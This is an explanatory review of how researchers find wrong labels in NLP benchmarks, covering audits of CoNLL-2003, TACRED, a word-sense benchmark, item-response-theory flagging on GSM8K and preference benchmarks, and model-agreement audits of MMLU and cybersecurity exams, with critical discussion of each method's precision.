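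In *Identifying Incorrect Labels in the CoNLL-2003 Corpus*, Reiss, Xu and colleagues (2020) searched a set of news articles in which annotators had marked the names of people, places and organisations. They first checked the labels that every model in an ensemble contradicted, then worked down to labels that fewer models contradicted. The share of wrong labels fell as fewer models disagreed, and they stopped when it dropped below 20%. For one ensemble of 17 models, about half of the names that all the models found but the corpus lacked were real omissions or errors. Over the whole search, 850 of 3,182 flagged labels (27%) were wrong.

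The team deliberately used mediocre models because they had trained them on the corpus itself, and a model that fits its training labels very closely will reproduce the mistakes in them. To get useful flags for the training articles, they had to predict the labels in each part of the corpus with models trained on the rest, as confident learning does. While reading around the flagged labels, they also found 470 wrong labels that no model had flagged. The flags therefore missed at least 36% of the errors, and probably more, since nobody searched the rest of the corpus as closely.

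### What correction did to the scores

Nahum and colleagues rescored nine models against the corrected labels. Their main measure was ROC AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen consistent item a higher score than a randomly chosen inconsistent one.

| Model | ROC AUC, stored labels | ROC AUC, corrected labels | Accuracy, stored labels | Accuracy, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
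| GPT-4 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 73% | 83% |
| PaLM2 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 71% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.91 | 74% | 83% |
| Llama 3 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 52% | 55% |
| DeBERTa, first trained on similar tasks | 0.93 | 0.91 | 87% | 87% |
| DeBERTa | 0.84 | 0.80 | 76% | 73% |

The paper's headline gain of "up to 15%" is relative. GPT-4's score rose 12 points, from 0.81 to 0.93, which moved it from third place to first. The plain DeBERTa, a much smaller model, fell from second to eighth.

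Some of the gain follows from the study's design. The experts could change a label only where it differed from the answer of the ensemble, which consisted of GPT-4 and PaLM2. With only two possible answers, every change made the label match the ensemble's answer and so raised the ensemble's accuracy. Llama 3's results are better evidence because it was not used to produce the main flags. Its ROC AUC rose by 11 points, but its accuracy rose by only 3.

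The two DeBERTa models had trained on the original labels of other items from the same datasets, and they seem to have learned the labellers' habits. Where the experts upheld the stored label or nobody disputed it, 36% of items were consistent and DeBERTa classified 35% as consistent. Where the experts overturned the label, 58% were consistent, but DeBERTa classified only 36% as consistent. This resembles the results for the ImageNet classifiers that did well on the original labels and badly on the corrected ones.

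Correcting the names corpus also did not raise the scores of models trained on the old labels. Reiss and colleagues fixed almost 8% of the test labels and rescored the models. Every score fell slightly, and the ranking stayed the same. The best model's F1, which balances missed names against false ones, fell from 0.932 to 0.927. After retraining on the corrected corpus, the three most recent models scored higher than they originally had. Whether scores rise therefore doesn't show whether a correction was right.

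### TACRED and its control sample

None of these audits gave the reviewers undisputed items for comparison, but the earlier *TACRED Revisited* (Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig, 2020) did. It examined TACRED, a dataset of about 106,000 sentences. Crowd workers had labelled each sentence with the relation between two marked names or phrases, such as employer or city of birth. There are 41 relations, and about 80% of the sentences have the label "no relation". The best models had stalled at an F1 of about 71.5%, and the researchers wanted to know how much of the shortfall came from wrong labels.

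They ran 49 models on the development and test sets and formed two groups. The *challenging* group contained every item that at least half the models got wrong. The *control* group contained up to 20 random items per relation, drawn from those that at least 39 models got right. Annotators who had a background in linguistics and had practised on 500 sentences then labelled both groups. Their options included the stored label and the models' answers, listed alphabetically without their sources. Two people judged each item, and a third, who could consult the stored label, settled disagreements.

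| Test set | Items | Labels changed | Share changed | Agreement between the two annotators (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenging | 1,923 | 960 | 49.9% | 0.85 |
| Control | 427 | 38 | 8.9% | 0.94 |

The development set gave almost the same result, with changes to 52.1% of the challenging items and 8.1% of the controls. Many of the errors are obvious. One sentence says that Alan Gross was arrested at Havana airport, and the label gave Havana as his city of residence. Another calls Benjamin Chertoff a cousin of Michael Chertoff, but the label recorded no family relation.

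The same annotators changed 49.9% of the labels in the challenging group but only 8.9% in the control group, so strictness alone cannot explain the higher rate. The models' failures did point to bad labels. The control group also shows that errors remain among items where most models match the reference label. The 960 changes in the challenging group alone amount to 6.2% of the test set, close to the 6.7% error rate that TACRED's builders had estimated from 300 random items.

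The 8.9% is not an error rate for the rest of the test set, because neither group included items that between 25 and 38 of the models got right. The researchers also sampled by relation, so 407 of the 427 controls had a positive label, while most of TACRED is "no relation". All 38 changes were among those 407. None of the 20 "no relation" controls changed, but so small a sample is compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%.

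On the revised test set, the 49 models' average F1 rose from 62.1% to 70.1%. Stoica, Platanios and Poczos (2021), in *Re-TACRED*, objected that a small, biased sample of hard sentences does not support general conclusions, and had crowd workers re-annotate the entire dataset. Workers had to get a perfect score on a qualification test. One in five of the sentences they were then given had a known answer, and the researchers discarded the work of anyone who got 80% or fewer of these right. The new labels differ from the old ones in 23.9% of sentences. In three-quarters of these cases, the old label was "no relation" and the new one is a relation. A sample of 20 controls could hardly have revealed this kind of error.

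However, the 23.9% also includes labels that changed because the team redefined several relations. In "Holly shows off a few pieces of her jewelry", for instance, "Holly" and "her" now count as having an identity relation, and such sentences make up nearly a tenth of TACRED. An organisation's "headquarters" now includes any branch or office. The researchers also dropped nearly 15,000 sentences, mostly because the marked phrases were confusing. Three models trained and tested on the new version scored 14.3 points higher on average, but that gain combines the effects of better labels, easier definitions, cleaner sentences and better training data.

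One of their experiments comes closer to isolating the effect of the label errors. They tested models trained on the old labels on both the old and new test sets, using only relations whose definitions had not changed. SpanBERT, the strongest of the three, rose from 75.0% to 78.9%, and the other two gained 2 to 3 points. These gains still include the effect of dropping sentences, but they give a much smaller estimate of how much wrong test labels had reduced these models' scores.

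### Word senses judged by lexicographers

By 2026, models were accurate enough for label errors to affect which one ranked first. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a system picks a word's meaning in context from the numbered senses in WordNet, a large lexical database. The benchmark has 4,917 items, and experts had already corrected it in 2022. The new corrected version is called lexEN.

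To find suspect labels, the researchers ran eight variants of GPT-5.5 and flagged an item if at least six contradicted the stored sense. This gave 363 flags. A threshold of five would have added 59 more, and a threshold of one would have given 867 in total. Three professional lexicographers, one of them a co-author, then independently judged every flagged item. They saw the full context and the complete list of senses, and could answer that no sense fitted. An item stayed in the benchmark only if at least two of them agreed on a sense.

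The review was mostly blind. The lexicographers did not see the stored label, the models' choices or each other's answers. But the software highlighted the senses that the earlier annotation or the models had favoured, without identifying the source of each highlight. According to the instructions, a highlight was not a hint, and the right sense might not be highlighted. The researchers did not measure whether the highlights influenced the lexicographers' answers.

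| Outcome | Items | Share of flags |
|---|---|---|
| Stored label replaced | 211 | 58% |
| Stored label confirmed | 96 | 26% |
| Removed: at least two lexicographers found no suitable answer | 27 | 7% |
| Removed: all three gave different answers | 29 | 8% |

Some replacements are clearly correct. In a sentence about American companies winning stakes in "auctioned fields", the stored sense was a piece of cleared farmland, and all three lexicographers chose the sense for oil or mineral fields. Some removals reflect gaps in WordNet. One writer wishes that political leaders were "mute", meaning quiet, but the only available sense was an inability to speak because of deafness.

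Flag precision is 58% if only replaced labels count, and 74% if removed items also count. Even the 58% may include some ambiguous items, because a replacement needed only two votes. All three lexicographers chose the same sense for 35.5% of the flagged items, and their kappa was 0.54. When the researchers merged closely related senses into broader ones, full agreement rose to 63.1% and kappa to 0.74. Merging senses at random also raises agreement, but by less than half as much, so the experts were mostly disagreeing about fine distinctions.

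The same predictions, scored against three successive sets of labels, give different rankings:

| System | Original labels | 2022 correction | lexEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 92.1% | 94.9% |
| ConSeC | 81.8% | 84.2% | 84.9% |
| SANDWiCH | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% |

SANDWiCH, a specialised system trained for this task, outscores every general-purpose model in the table on the original labels but trails the top three by about ten points on lexEN. A different one of those three ranks first under each version of the labels, but none of the gaps between them on lexEN is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

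GPT-5.5 had an advantage, since the lexicographers could change a label only where GPT-5.5 had disputed it. The new labels turned 190 of its answers from wrong to right and 5 from right to wrong. But this advantage doesn't fully explain the gains, because Claude Fable 5, which came out after the flagging, also gained 177 correct answers and lost 17. On the 307 reviewed items that stayed in the benchmark, Claude Fable 5 scored 68.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 66.1%.

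Philippov and colleagues also take the gains as evidence against contamination, since a model that had memorised the old labels would lose points when they changed. The way they chose the items weakens this argument, because if GPT-5.5 had memorised a wrong label, it would have repeated it and the item would never have reached the lexicographers.

The specialised systems had trained on an older corpus that also contained errors. The researchers relabelled that corpus with GPT-5.5 and retrained one of the systems, BEM, without changing its design. Its accuracy rose from 77.7% to 81.1% on the original test labels and from 77.2% to 83.3% on the 2022 correction. GPT-5.5 had no part in making either set of test labels, so BEM's gains did not come simply from learning GPT-5.5's preferences.

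GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 95.6%, and made about 214 mistakes. Roughly half of them fall on the 307 reviewed items, which make up 6% of the benchmark and on which the lexicographers often disagreed. With broader senses, GPT-5.5's accuracy on these items rises from 66% to 87%, and its score on the full benchmark rises to 98.7%. The broader senses come from the researchers' own language-learning product, but three public groupings also raised the top models' average on the reviewed items, to between 78% and 81%.

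Unlike the TACRED audit, this one had no human-checked control sample, as the authors acknowledge. Instead, they counted the unflagged labels that five other model families unanimously rejected, and found 16 among 4,554 items (0.35%). This is weak evidence that the remaining labels are right, because leading models tend to share mistakes. On the reviewed items, the top three models agreed with each other (kappa 0.79) far more than with the lexicographers (0.55). For the phrase "negotiation text", the stored label and all three models' answers gave "negotiation" the sense of a discussion, while all three lexicographers chose the activity of negotiating. The check by other models would also miss an error of this kind among the unflagged items.

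## Using the answers of many models to find bad items

Comparing strong and weak models helps distinguish items with wrong reference labels from hard items. Strong models do better than weak ones on hard items but tend to do worse on items with wrong labels, because their correct answers are marked wrong. Counting how many models contradict the label doesn't separate the two kinds of item, because many models fail both.

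*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* gives an example from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Sasha scores 14 points in a basketball game, and Julie scores 4 fewer. In the next game, Sasha scores 6 fewer than Julie did in the first. Sasha therefore scores 4 in the second game and 18 in total, but the reference label is 14. A weak model that overlooks the second game would be marked correct.

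Suppose ten models, numbered from weakest to strongest, each answer two items. One item is hard and has a right label, and the other has a wrong label. A 1 means the model's answer matches the label.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard item, right label | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 40% |
| Item with a wrong label | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 40% |

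The hard item and the item with the wrong label have the same average score, so a rule based on the average would treat them alike. But three of the four matches come from the stronger half of the models on the hard item and from the weaker half on the mislabeled item. When the models are ordered from weakest to strongest, the correlation between matching the label and a model's place in the order is +0.57 for the hard item and −0.57 for the mislabeled item.

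### One ability behind all the answers

Exam designers have long used such patterns to check their questions. One of their main tools is *item response theory*, a family of statistical models that give the probability of a correct answer based on the test taker's ability and a few properties of the item. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of analysis to nine AI benchmarks in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*.

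They started from the common practice of summing up a model's performance in one mean score. If that score is a complete summary, two models with the same score are equally able, whichever questions they got right. Suppose also that, for a given ability, success on one item has no bearing on success on another. Every item must then follow the *Rasch model*, the simplest in item response theory:

P(correct) = σ(θ − z)

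Here θ is the model's ability, z is the item's difficulty, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success. The chance is 73% if its ability is one unit above the difficulty and 27% if it is one unit below.

Items differ in difficulty, but on all of them the chance of success rises with ability. Across a group of models, success on one item should therefore go together with success on any other. Truong and colleagues used three statistics to find items that break this pattern:

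| Statistic | What it measures | Expected range |
|---|---|---|
| Average tetrachoric correlation | How far success on the item goes with success on each of the other items | Zero or above |
| Item scalability | The item's total covariance with the other items, relative to what random variation would produce | Zero or above |
| Item–total correlation | How far success on the item goes with a high total score | Above zero |

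The *tetrachoric correlation* assumes that a model gets an item right when its hidden, continuous performance on that item is above some threshold. It estimates how strongly the hidden performances on two items must correlate to produce the observed results. For example, if 50 of 100 models get both items right, 30 get both wrong, 10 get only the first right and 10 get only the second right, the correlation is positive because 50 × 30 is more than 10 × 10. If the second item has two options and its label is reversed, the 50 models that had both right now have only the first right, and the 30 that had both wrong now have only the second right. That leaves 10 with both right and 10 with both wrong, so the correlation becomes negative.

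A negative value means that an item doesn't fit with the others, which can happen even if its label is right. A benchmark may test several skills, and Truong and colleagues show that correlations can turn negative when a skill that helps on one item hurts on another. AIR-Bench, which tests how models handle harmful requests, has an item like this. The prompt asks, in imitation slang, for a story about a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur", where "bird" means a woman. Models that took the word literally and wrote about birds scored better than models that understood the slang.

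The statistics also need most of the items to be sound. In an earlier draft, Truong and colleagues simulated 100 models answering 200 questions, about half of which favoured weaker models. The correlation statistics did no better than chance at finding the bad questions. A simpler explanation than the one in the draft is that when half the items favour weaker models, the total score no longer measures ability, so an item's correlation with that score can't show whether the item is bad. Truong and colleagues present the result as proof that no single detector suits every kind of flaw.

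### Fifty questions from each of nine benchmarks

The researchers took existing results from HELM, a public leaderboard, with between 40 and 91 models per benchmark. They ranked the questions by average tetrachoric correlation and had people review the 50 most suspicious in each benchmark:

- Two licensed medical professionals reviewed MedQA and two medical subjects from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exams.
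- A psychologist who specialises in maths assessment reviewed GSM8K and MMLU's high-school maths questions.
- A native speaker reviewed ThaiExam, and one of AIR-Bench's original authors reviewed that benchmark.
- For OpenBookQA (elementary science) and five other MMLU subjects, the check relied on public sources such as Wikipedia.

Some of the errors they found are obvious. In one econometrics question, the label defines a parsimonious model as one that "includes too many variables". A ThaiExam question asks how many nouns a passage contains. The answer, seven, is not among the options, probably because the software that scanned the exam misread the Thai numeral for seven as the similar-looking three. In a chemistry question, a formula meant as an explanation was listed as the first option. This moved the real options down one place, but the label still pointed to the old position.

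The paper's text gives only the highest of the nine precision figures, 84% (42 of 50 questions), and the lower ones appear only in a chart. A news article, Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), overstates the result by presenting 84% as the precision across all nine benchmarks.

The 84% counts ambiguous questions and faulty grading as well as wrong labels, so it isn't strictly the precision of flags for wrong labels. The difference is large for GSM8K. HELM's grader takes the last number in a response as the answer and compares it literally with the label, so "15.0" doesn't match "15". When people checked the first 100 GSM8K questions without any flagging, they counted about 30 as invalid. About 28 of these were grading problems, one was ambiguous and one had a wrong label. By this count, a flagging rule for GSM8K would have to be right much more than 30% of the time to be useful.

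The review also had no control items, and some of the reviewers' objections are doubtful. One OpenBookQA question asks whether cold-blooded animals are often "fast", "large", "hairless" or "slow". The stored label is "hairless", and the reviewers changed it to "slow". But fish, reptiles and amphibians have no hair, so the original label is at least defensible.

To save the experts time, Truong and colleagues also tried using OpenAI's model o1 for a first pass. They gave it each question with its label and several graded responses. It had to solve the question, then look for a wrong label, ambiguity or faulty grading, and briefly explain any objection, so that people only had to check its reasons. They report that, on the same 100 GSM8K questions, o1 identified invalid ones with 98% precision. That is hard to reconcile with only about 30 invalid questions, since a single false alarm would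 reduce precision to 97%. The 98% may be the share of all 100 questions that o1 classified correctly. Most of the faults were also mismatched number formats, which are much easier to recognise than a wrong label on a medical question.

The same problem may explain the paper's most striking result. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, ranked third from last on GSM8K before revision and second after it. The introduction reports this without listing the other models or their scores. In an earlier revision, Vendrow and colleagues had marked 88 of the 997 questions as ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Removing those could raise a score by at most about a tenth, for instance from 87% to 95%. DeepSeek-R1 could therefore rise so far only if the other models' scores were very close together or the grading also changed. In either case, the rise is weak evidence that wrong labels alone caused its low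 rank.

Truong and colleagues could also measure recall, using those 88 questions as the standard. All three statistics found bad questions faster than ranking by how much the models' results varied, but each missed different ones. The standard was incomplete too, since the expert found another 16 invalid questions that the earlier revision had missed.

In Stanford AIMS Lab's *Fantastic Bugs*, precision rose with the number of models, the number of organisations they came from, and how large and recent they were. The paper recommends using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. That is a small group compared with the thousands of people who take a typical exam, and models from the same developer tend to make the same mistakes. The paper's models are also dated now. An October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the highest average, so newer models would probably give better flags.

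### A response curve with a ceiling

The Rasch curve always climbs towards 100%, so it cannot describe an item that strong models fail. Sander Land and Daniel Bikel, of the AI company Writer, used a more flexible curve in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, published in May 2026. It is called the four-parameter logistic model:

P(match) = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

As before, θ is the model's ability. The other four numbers belong to the item:

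- a, the *discrimination*, sets how steeply the curve changes with ability.
- b, the *difficulty*, is the ability at which the curve is halfway between its two ends.
- c, the *floor*, is the chance that a very weak model matches the reference label. With four options and pure guessing, it is 25%.
- d, the *ceiling*, is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model matches the label.

A ceiling below 1 can account for occasional mistakes by able test takers. A ceiling near 0 means that the strongest models almost never match the label, which suggests that the label is wrong. Estimating the ceiling, d, for every item and flagging the lowest values has two problems. First, the estimates cluster at the two ends, and items within each cluster can't be usefully ranked. Of 19,164 items, 12,357 had a ceiling above 0.999 and 151 had one below 0.001. Second, the fitting procedure can settle on a poor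 solution. One mislabelled item received a ceiling of 0.73, although strong models did worse on it than weak ones.

Land and Bikel therefore fitted each item twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0. Putting these values into the formula gives two simpler curves:

- With d = 1, P = c + (1 − c) · σ(a(θ − b)).
- With d = 0, P = c · (1 − σ(a(θ − b))).

Since they require a to be positive, σ rises with ability. The first curve therefore climbs from c towards 1, and the second drops from c towards 0. With a = 1, b = 0 and c = 25%, the chances of matching the label are:

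| Ability θ | −2 | 0 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling 1 | 34% | 62.5% | 91% |
| Ceiling 0 | 22% | 12.5% | 3% |

The indicator is the difference in how well the two curves fit the actual results:

Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1)

Here ℓ is the *log-likelihood* per model, the average logarithm of the probability that the fitted curve gives to each model's actual result. A better fit has a higher ℓ. If Δℓ is above zero, the falling curve fits better and the item is flagged.

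The ten-model example shows the arithmetic. To keep it simple, let each curve have only two heights, one for the weaker five models and one for the stronger five. On the item with the wrong label, three of the weaker five and one of the stronger five match. A falling curve can have exactly these heights, 60% and 20%. A rising curve cannot, and it comes closest by staying flat at 40%. The total log-likelihoods are:

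- falling: 3 ln 0.6 + 2 ln 0.4 + 1 ln 0.2 + 4 ln 0.8 = −5.87
- rising: 4 ln 0.4 + 6 ln 0.6 = −6.73

Dividing by ten models gives Δℓ = −0.587 − (−0.673) = 0.086. For the hard item, the same calculation gives −0.086.

The models' abilities have to be estimated from the same benchmarks, which may contain many bad items. To limit the effect of those items, Land and Bikel first estimated ability from 16,300 items on which models that answered correctly also tended to score well on the rest of the same subset. They then kept those abilities fixed and fitted the curves to all 19,164 items. They had already removed items on which every general-purpose model gave the same answer, because these items show no difference between strong and weak models. The removed items included 27 that every such model missed, which the researchers inspected separately.

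### How much the curve adds to a simple count

The study covered 20,986 items from seven benchmarks and 114 models, from small open models to the leading systems of 2026. Three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice tests: GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, and versions of GSM8K and of MATH, a set of competition problems. The other four are *preference benchmarks*, where each item has a request and two or more responses, and the reference label marks one response as the best. Researchers use these to test *reward models*, which score responses during chatbot training. Six of the 114 models were reward models.

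The researchers compared their indicator with simpler ways of ranking the same items:

| Ranking rule | Wrong labels in the top 100 | Wrong labels in the top 200 | Wrong or subjective labels in the top 874 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling curve against rising curve (Δℓ) | 98.0% | 95.0% | 81.0% |
| Disagreement by the ten strongest models | 89.0% | 91.5% | 78.6% |
| Low correlation with the rest of the subset | 98.0% | 88.0% | 67.2% |
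| Low estimated ceiling (d) | 95.0% | 87.0% | 73.8% |
| Disagreement by all models | 80.0% | 73.5% | 66.2% |

An item is "subjective" if either response is acceptable, which makes it ambiguous in the sense used here. The columns for the top 100 and 200 exclude subjective items, so someone working down the full list would also find some of them. The last column covers all 874 items with Δℓ above zero.

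Most of the gain comes from giving strong models more weight. Among the top 200 items, counting disagreement by all the models finds 147 wrong labels, counting only the ten strongest finds 183, and the fitted curves find 190. The correlation rule, which closely resembles one of the statistics Truong and colleagues used, performs as well as the new indicator at the very top of the list but much worse further down.

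The curves are also worth using only with many models. When Land and Bikel repeated the test with 57 models, precision in the top 100 was still 97%. With 15 models it was 85.2%, almost the same as the 84.7% from asking the ten strongest. With seven models, counting disagreements did better than the curves, at 75% versus 71%.

About 3% of the unflagged items had wrong or subjective labels, compared with 81% of the flagged ones. But there are about 18,300 unflagged items, so roughly 550 of them are bad, while 708 of the flagged items are. By these figures, the flags caught a little over half of the bad items.

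RM-Bench, a preference benchmark, supplied 596 of the 874 flagged items, while the three multiple-choice tests together supplied only 32. RM-Bench also reuses each request in several versions, so one mistake can account for several flags. The 81% therefore mainly reflects how RM-Bench made its preference labels.

Some errors passed from one benchmark to another before anyone caught them. One question asks how far a hawk's prey travels along a curved path as it falls. The answer to the original calculus problem is 209.1 metres. MMLU-Pro turned the problem into a ten-option question and labelled 198.7 as correct, although 209.1 was among the options. JudgeBench then reused the item and its label. It pairs a response that answers 198.7 with one that answers 202.7, so the supposedly better response is also wrong.

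### The judge was another model

The 95% and the 81% come from an automated evaluator, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, not from human reviewers. Land and Bikel used it because they considered it impractical for people to review about 20,000 items. For each item, the evaluator received up to three arguments for the reference label and up to three for the strongest alternative, all written by high-performing models. It then classified the label as correct, wrong or subjective, or marked the item as unsure.

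This makes the test partly circular. The indicator flags items where strong models' answers disagree with the label, and the evaluator is itself a strong model that judges from other strong models' arguments. If they all share a mistake, the flag counts as correct. The 3% for unflagged items has the same weakness, because strong models' answers mostly match those labels. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models, but removing it left the ranking almost unchanged and precision in the top 100 at 98%. This rules out that its own answers affected the flags, but answers it shares with other models could still have done so.

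RM-Bench is designed to catch reward models that prefer style to substance, so its hard items pair a very short response, marked as better, with a long, neatly formatted one that contains a planted error. Of the hard chat items, 32% were flagged, compared with 15% of the easy ones, where the better response has the fuller style. Some of the hard items are certainly bad. In one, the request is for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays, but the response marked as better only restates the task in a sentence, while the other contains a working program.

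Other cases are less clear. In one pair of recipes for opor ayam, an Indonesian chicken dish, one response has a planted error that calls the dish a soup instead of a curry. But its recipe is more authentic and, unlike the other, doesn't break off halfway. Whether the label is wrong depends on what the benchmark should reward, and an evaluator that shares the other models' preference for detailed answers cannot settle that.

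Land and Bikel read every item with Δℓ above 0.05 themselves, except those in GPQA. These included 374 items from RM-Bench. They found that GPT-5.4 recognised many real failures but sometimes defended a label that they would have called subjective. Their reading supports the flags, but the precision figures still come from the evaluator. They also defined error broadly. In one geometry item, both responses reach the correct answer, but Land and Bikel called the label wrong because the response marked as better omits the brackets from a formula. A stricter reviewer might call that item ambiguous instead.

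GPQA's questions are too specialised for non-experts to judge, so the researchers assumed that all 165 of its labels in the study were right. This assumption hardly affects the headline figures, because only six GPQA items were flagged. Even if all six labels were wrong, precision among the 874 flagged items would rise by less than one percentage point.

Nobody tested whether the method can tell wrong labels from difficult questions on an expert exam. Land and Bikel suggest that on the six flagged items, weak models guess while strong ones choose a plausible wrong option. That would produce the same falling curve as a wrong label, and they acknowledge that the models' results alone cannot separate the two. One of the six items asks which data-handling mistakes are the most common sources of hard-to-spot errors in genomics. The reference answer lists two mistakes, and the leading alternative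 adds a third. Only specialists could judge whether the models or the label are wrong, and even they might disagree.

### A reward model that agrees with the errors

The flagged items can also help detect contaminated models. A contaminated model can reproduce wrong labels, so unusually high agreement with those labels is a warning sign.

Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a high scorer on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, was the only reward model that showed anything unusual. On the preference benchmarks, it agreed with 78% of the reference labels that the indicator had flagged most strongly, compared with 38% for the other reward models. On the multiple-choice tests, no reward model stood out in this way.

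Land and Bikel offer two explanations. The model's training data includes 40 million pairs of responses from public preference datasets, which may overlap with the benchmarks. Its developers may also have used benchmark scores to choose their data or their final model, which would favour a version that reproduces patterns in the benchmarks, including their flaws. The developers have not released the training data for this version, so the researchers could not search it for the flagged items.

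A third possibility follows from the way RM-Bench works. A reward model trained to ignore length and formatting would often choose the short response on the hard items, and so would agree with many of the flagged labels without having seen any of them. Land and Bikel note that a model may share a benchmark's labelling rule for other reasons, and they treat the 78% as grounds for an inspection, not as proof of contamination. New pairs written in the same style, with labels that people have checked, could test this. If the model still preferred short responses to better long ones, it would have learned the rule, and if it didn't, contamination would become more likely.

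## Multiple-choice exams on which models agree against the key

Checking whether a few strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key is simpler than fitting response curves. Two audits from late 2026 flagged questions this way. The flagged keys were wrong 91% of the time on general academic exams, but only about 25% of the time on cybersecurity benchmarks.

### Twelve models against the MMLU key

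Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder released the academic audit as a preprint on 1 December 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They flagged the 69 questions on which all twelve models chose the same option and the key gave a different one.

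One flagged question asks how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and GDP. The answer in the key was that both fall, but all twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. The models are right, because the purchase adds as much to domestic spending as it subtracts from net exports, and GDP includes both.

Yue and Vance judged 63 of the 69 keys wrong and left the other six questions unresolved. The models' shared answer was right in 61 of the 63 cases. In one of the remaining two, no option was fully correct, and in the other, experts chose an option that neither the key nor the models had given. Flag precision is 63/69, or 91%, with a 95% interval of about 82% to 96%.

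EconoTimes describes the judges only as the researchers and "experts", and doesn't report what evidence they used or whether they knew which answer was the key. But an earlier review had already rejected 34 of the 63 keys, so the result doesn't depend on their judgement alone. Even if Yue and Vance were wrong about all the other 29, precision would be 49%, about twice the cybersecurity figure.

### Which questions the 5,406 are

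The earlier review is MMLU-Redux, described in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024). Fourteen experts checked 5,700 questions, 100 drawn at random from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, with none flagged beforehand. The experts first decided whether the question and its options were clear, then whether exactly one option was right, and finally whether the key gave that option. They searched for each question's original source and, if they found none, checked textbooks or the websites of governments and other reputable bodies. They could overrule a source that agreed with the key. The review wasn't blind, since checking the key was part of the task.

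Gema and colleagues estimate, weighting subjects by size, that 6.49% of MMLU's questions have some fault. Only 1.42% have a wrong key, where the question is clear and has one right option but the key gives another. The rest are mostly unclear questions (2.47%) or questions with several right options (1.54%). The wrong keys are unevenly spread across subjects. Of the 107 in the sample, 33 were in virology and 21 in college chemistry, while 29 subjects had none.

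The news account doesn't say how Yue and Vance chose their 5,406 questions, but they most likely started from MMLU-Redux and left out the questions with no single right answer. Their set contains 85 keys that MMLU-Redux had corrected, whereas a random 5,406 of MMLU's 14,042 questions would contain only about 41 of the 107. MMLU-Redux also has 5,469 questions that are either sound or have a plainly wrong key, which is close to 5,406.

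If so, the 91% comes from a set from which experts had already removed most ambiguous questions, and the same rule would probably do somewhat worse on the original MMLU. The MMLU-Redux experts would also have looked at the 29 newly rejected keys and accepted them. EconoTimes says the earlier work did not cover these questions, which could mean that the experts found no fault in them or never saw them.

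### The same kind of flag on security questions

In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) ran ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks. They flagged a question if at least half of the models that gave a readable answer agreed on one that differed from the key. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then checked most of the flagged questions by searching authoritative sources, such as public vulnerability databases and internet standards. The possible verdicts were that the key was right, the models' answer was right, both were wrong, or the evidence was inconclusive.

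| | MMLU audit | Cybersecurity audit |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 5,406 | 48,662 |
| Agreement needed for a flag | All 12 models | At least half of up to 10 models |
| Flagged | 69 (1.3%) | 1,140 (2.3%) |
| Checked | 69 | 998 |
| Key wrong, models right | 61 | 238 |
| Key wrong, models also wrong | 2 | 16 |
| Key upheld | 0 | 653 |
| Unresolved | 6 | 91 |
| Flag precision | 91% | 25% |

Berriche and colleagues report a precision of 23.8%, counting only the 238 cases where the models were right. Adding the 16 cases where both the models and the key were wrong raises the precision to 25% and makes it comparable with the MMLU audit's figure. Unresolved cases make up about 9% of the checked flags in both audits, so they don't explain the difference in precision between the two.

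Some of the confirmed errors are simple. One question asks for the total length of an internet packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of data. The key was 60 bytes, but the correct answer is 52.

The checker was one of the ten models, so it could have favoured answers it had helped to flag, but it upheld the key in about two-thirds of cases. Two people reviewed 50 of its rulings, chosen to cover all four outcomes, and confirmed 46 (95% interval 81% to 97%). Of the other four, two were mistakes and two couldn't be settled from the cited evidence. Even at the low end of that interval, with 19% of the 653 upheld keys wrong, precision would be only about 38%. Checking errors therefore can't explain most of the gap.

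### Most of the gap comes from false alarms

For every 10,000 questions, the MMLU rule produced about 117 confirmed errors and 11 unconfirmed flags. If the unchecked cybersecurity flags resemble the checked ones, that rule produced about 60 confirmed errors and 175 unconfirmed flags.

Reducing the unconfirmed flags to the MMLU rate would have raised precision on the cybersecurity questions to about 84%. Doubling the confirmed errors to match MMLU, with the same number of unconfirmed flags, would have raised it only to 40%. Of the terms in the precision formula, the chance that models disagree with a correct label matters most here.

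A looser rule is one reason for the false alarms. Of the 1,140 flags, 405 had at least 75% agreement, and only 84 were unanimous. For the other 735, nearly two-thirds of the total, more than a quarter of the models gave a different answer. In the corpus of names that Reiss and colleagues searched, precision fell as fewer models contradicted the label. Berriche and colleagues don't report precision for the unanimous flags, so we can't tell from their audit how much a stricter rule would have helped.

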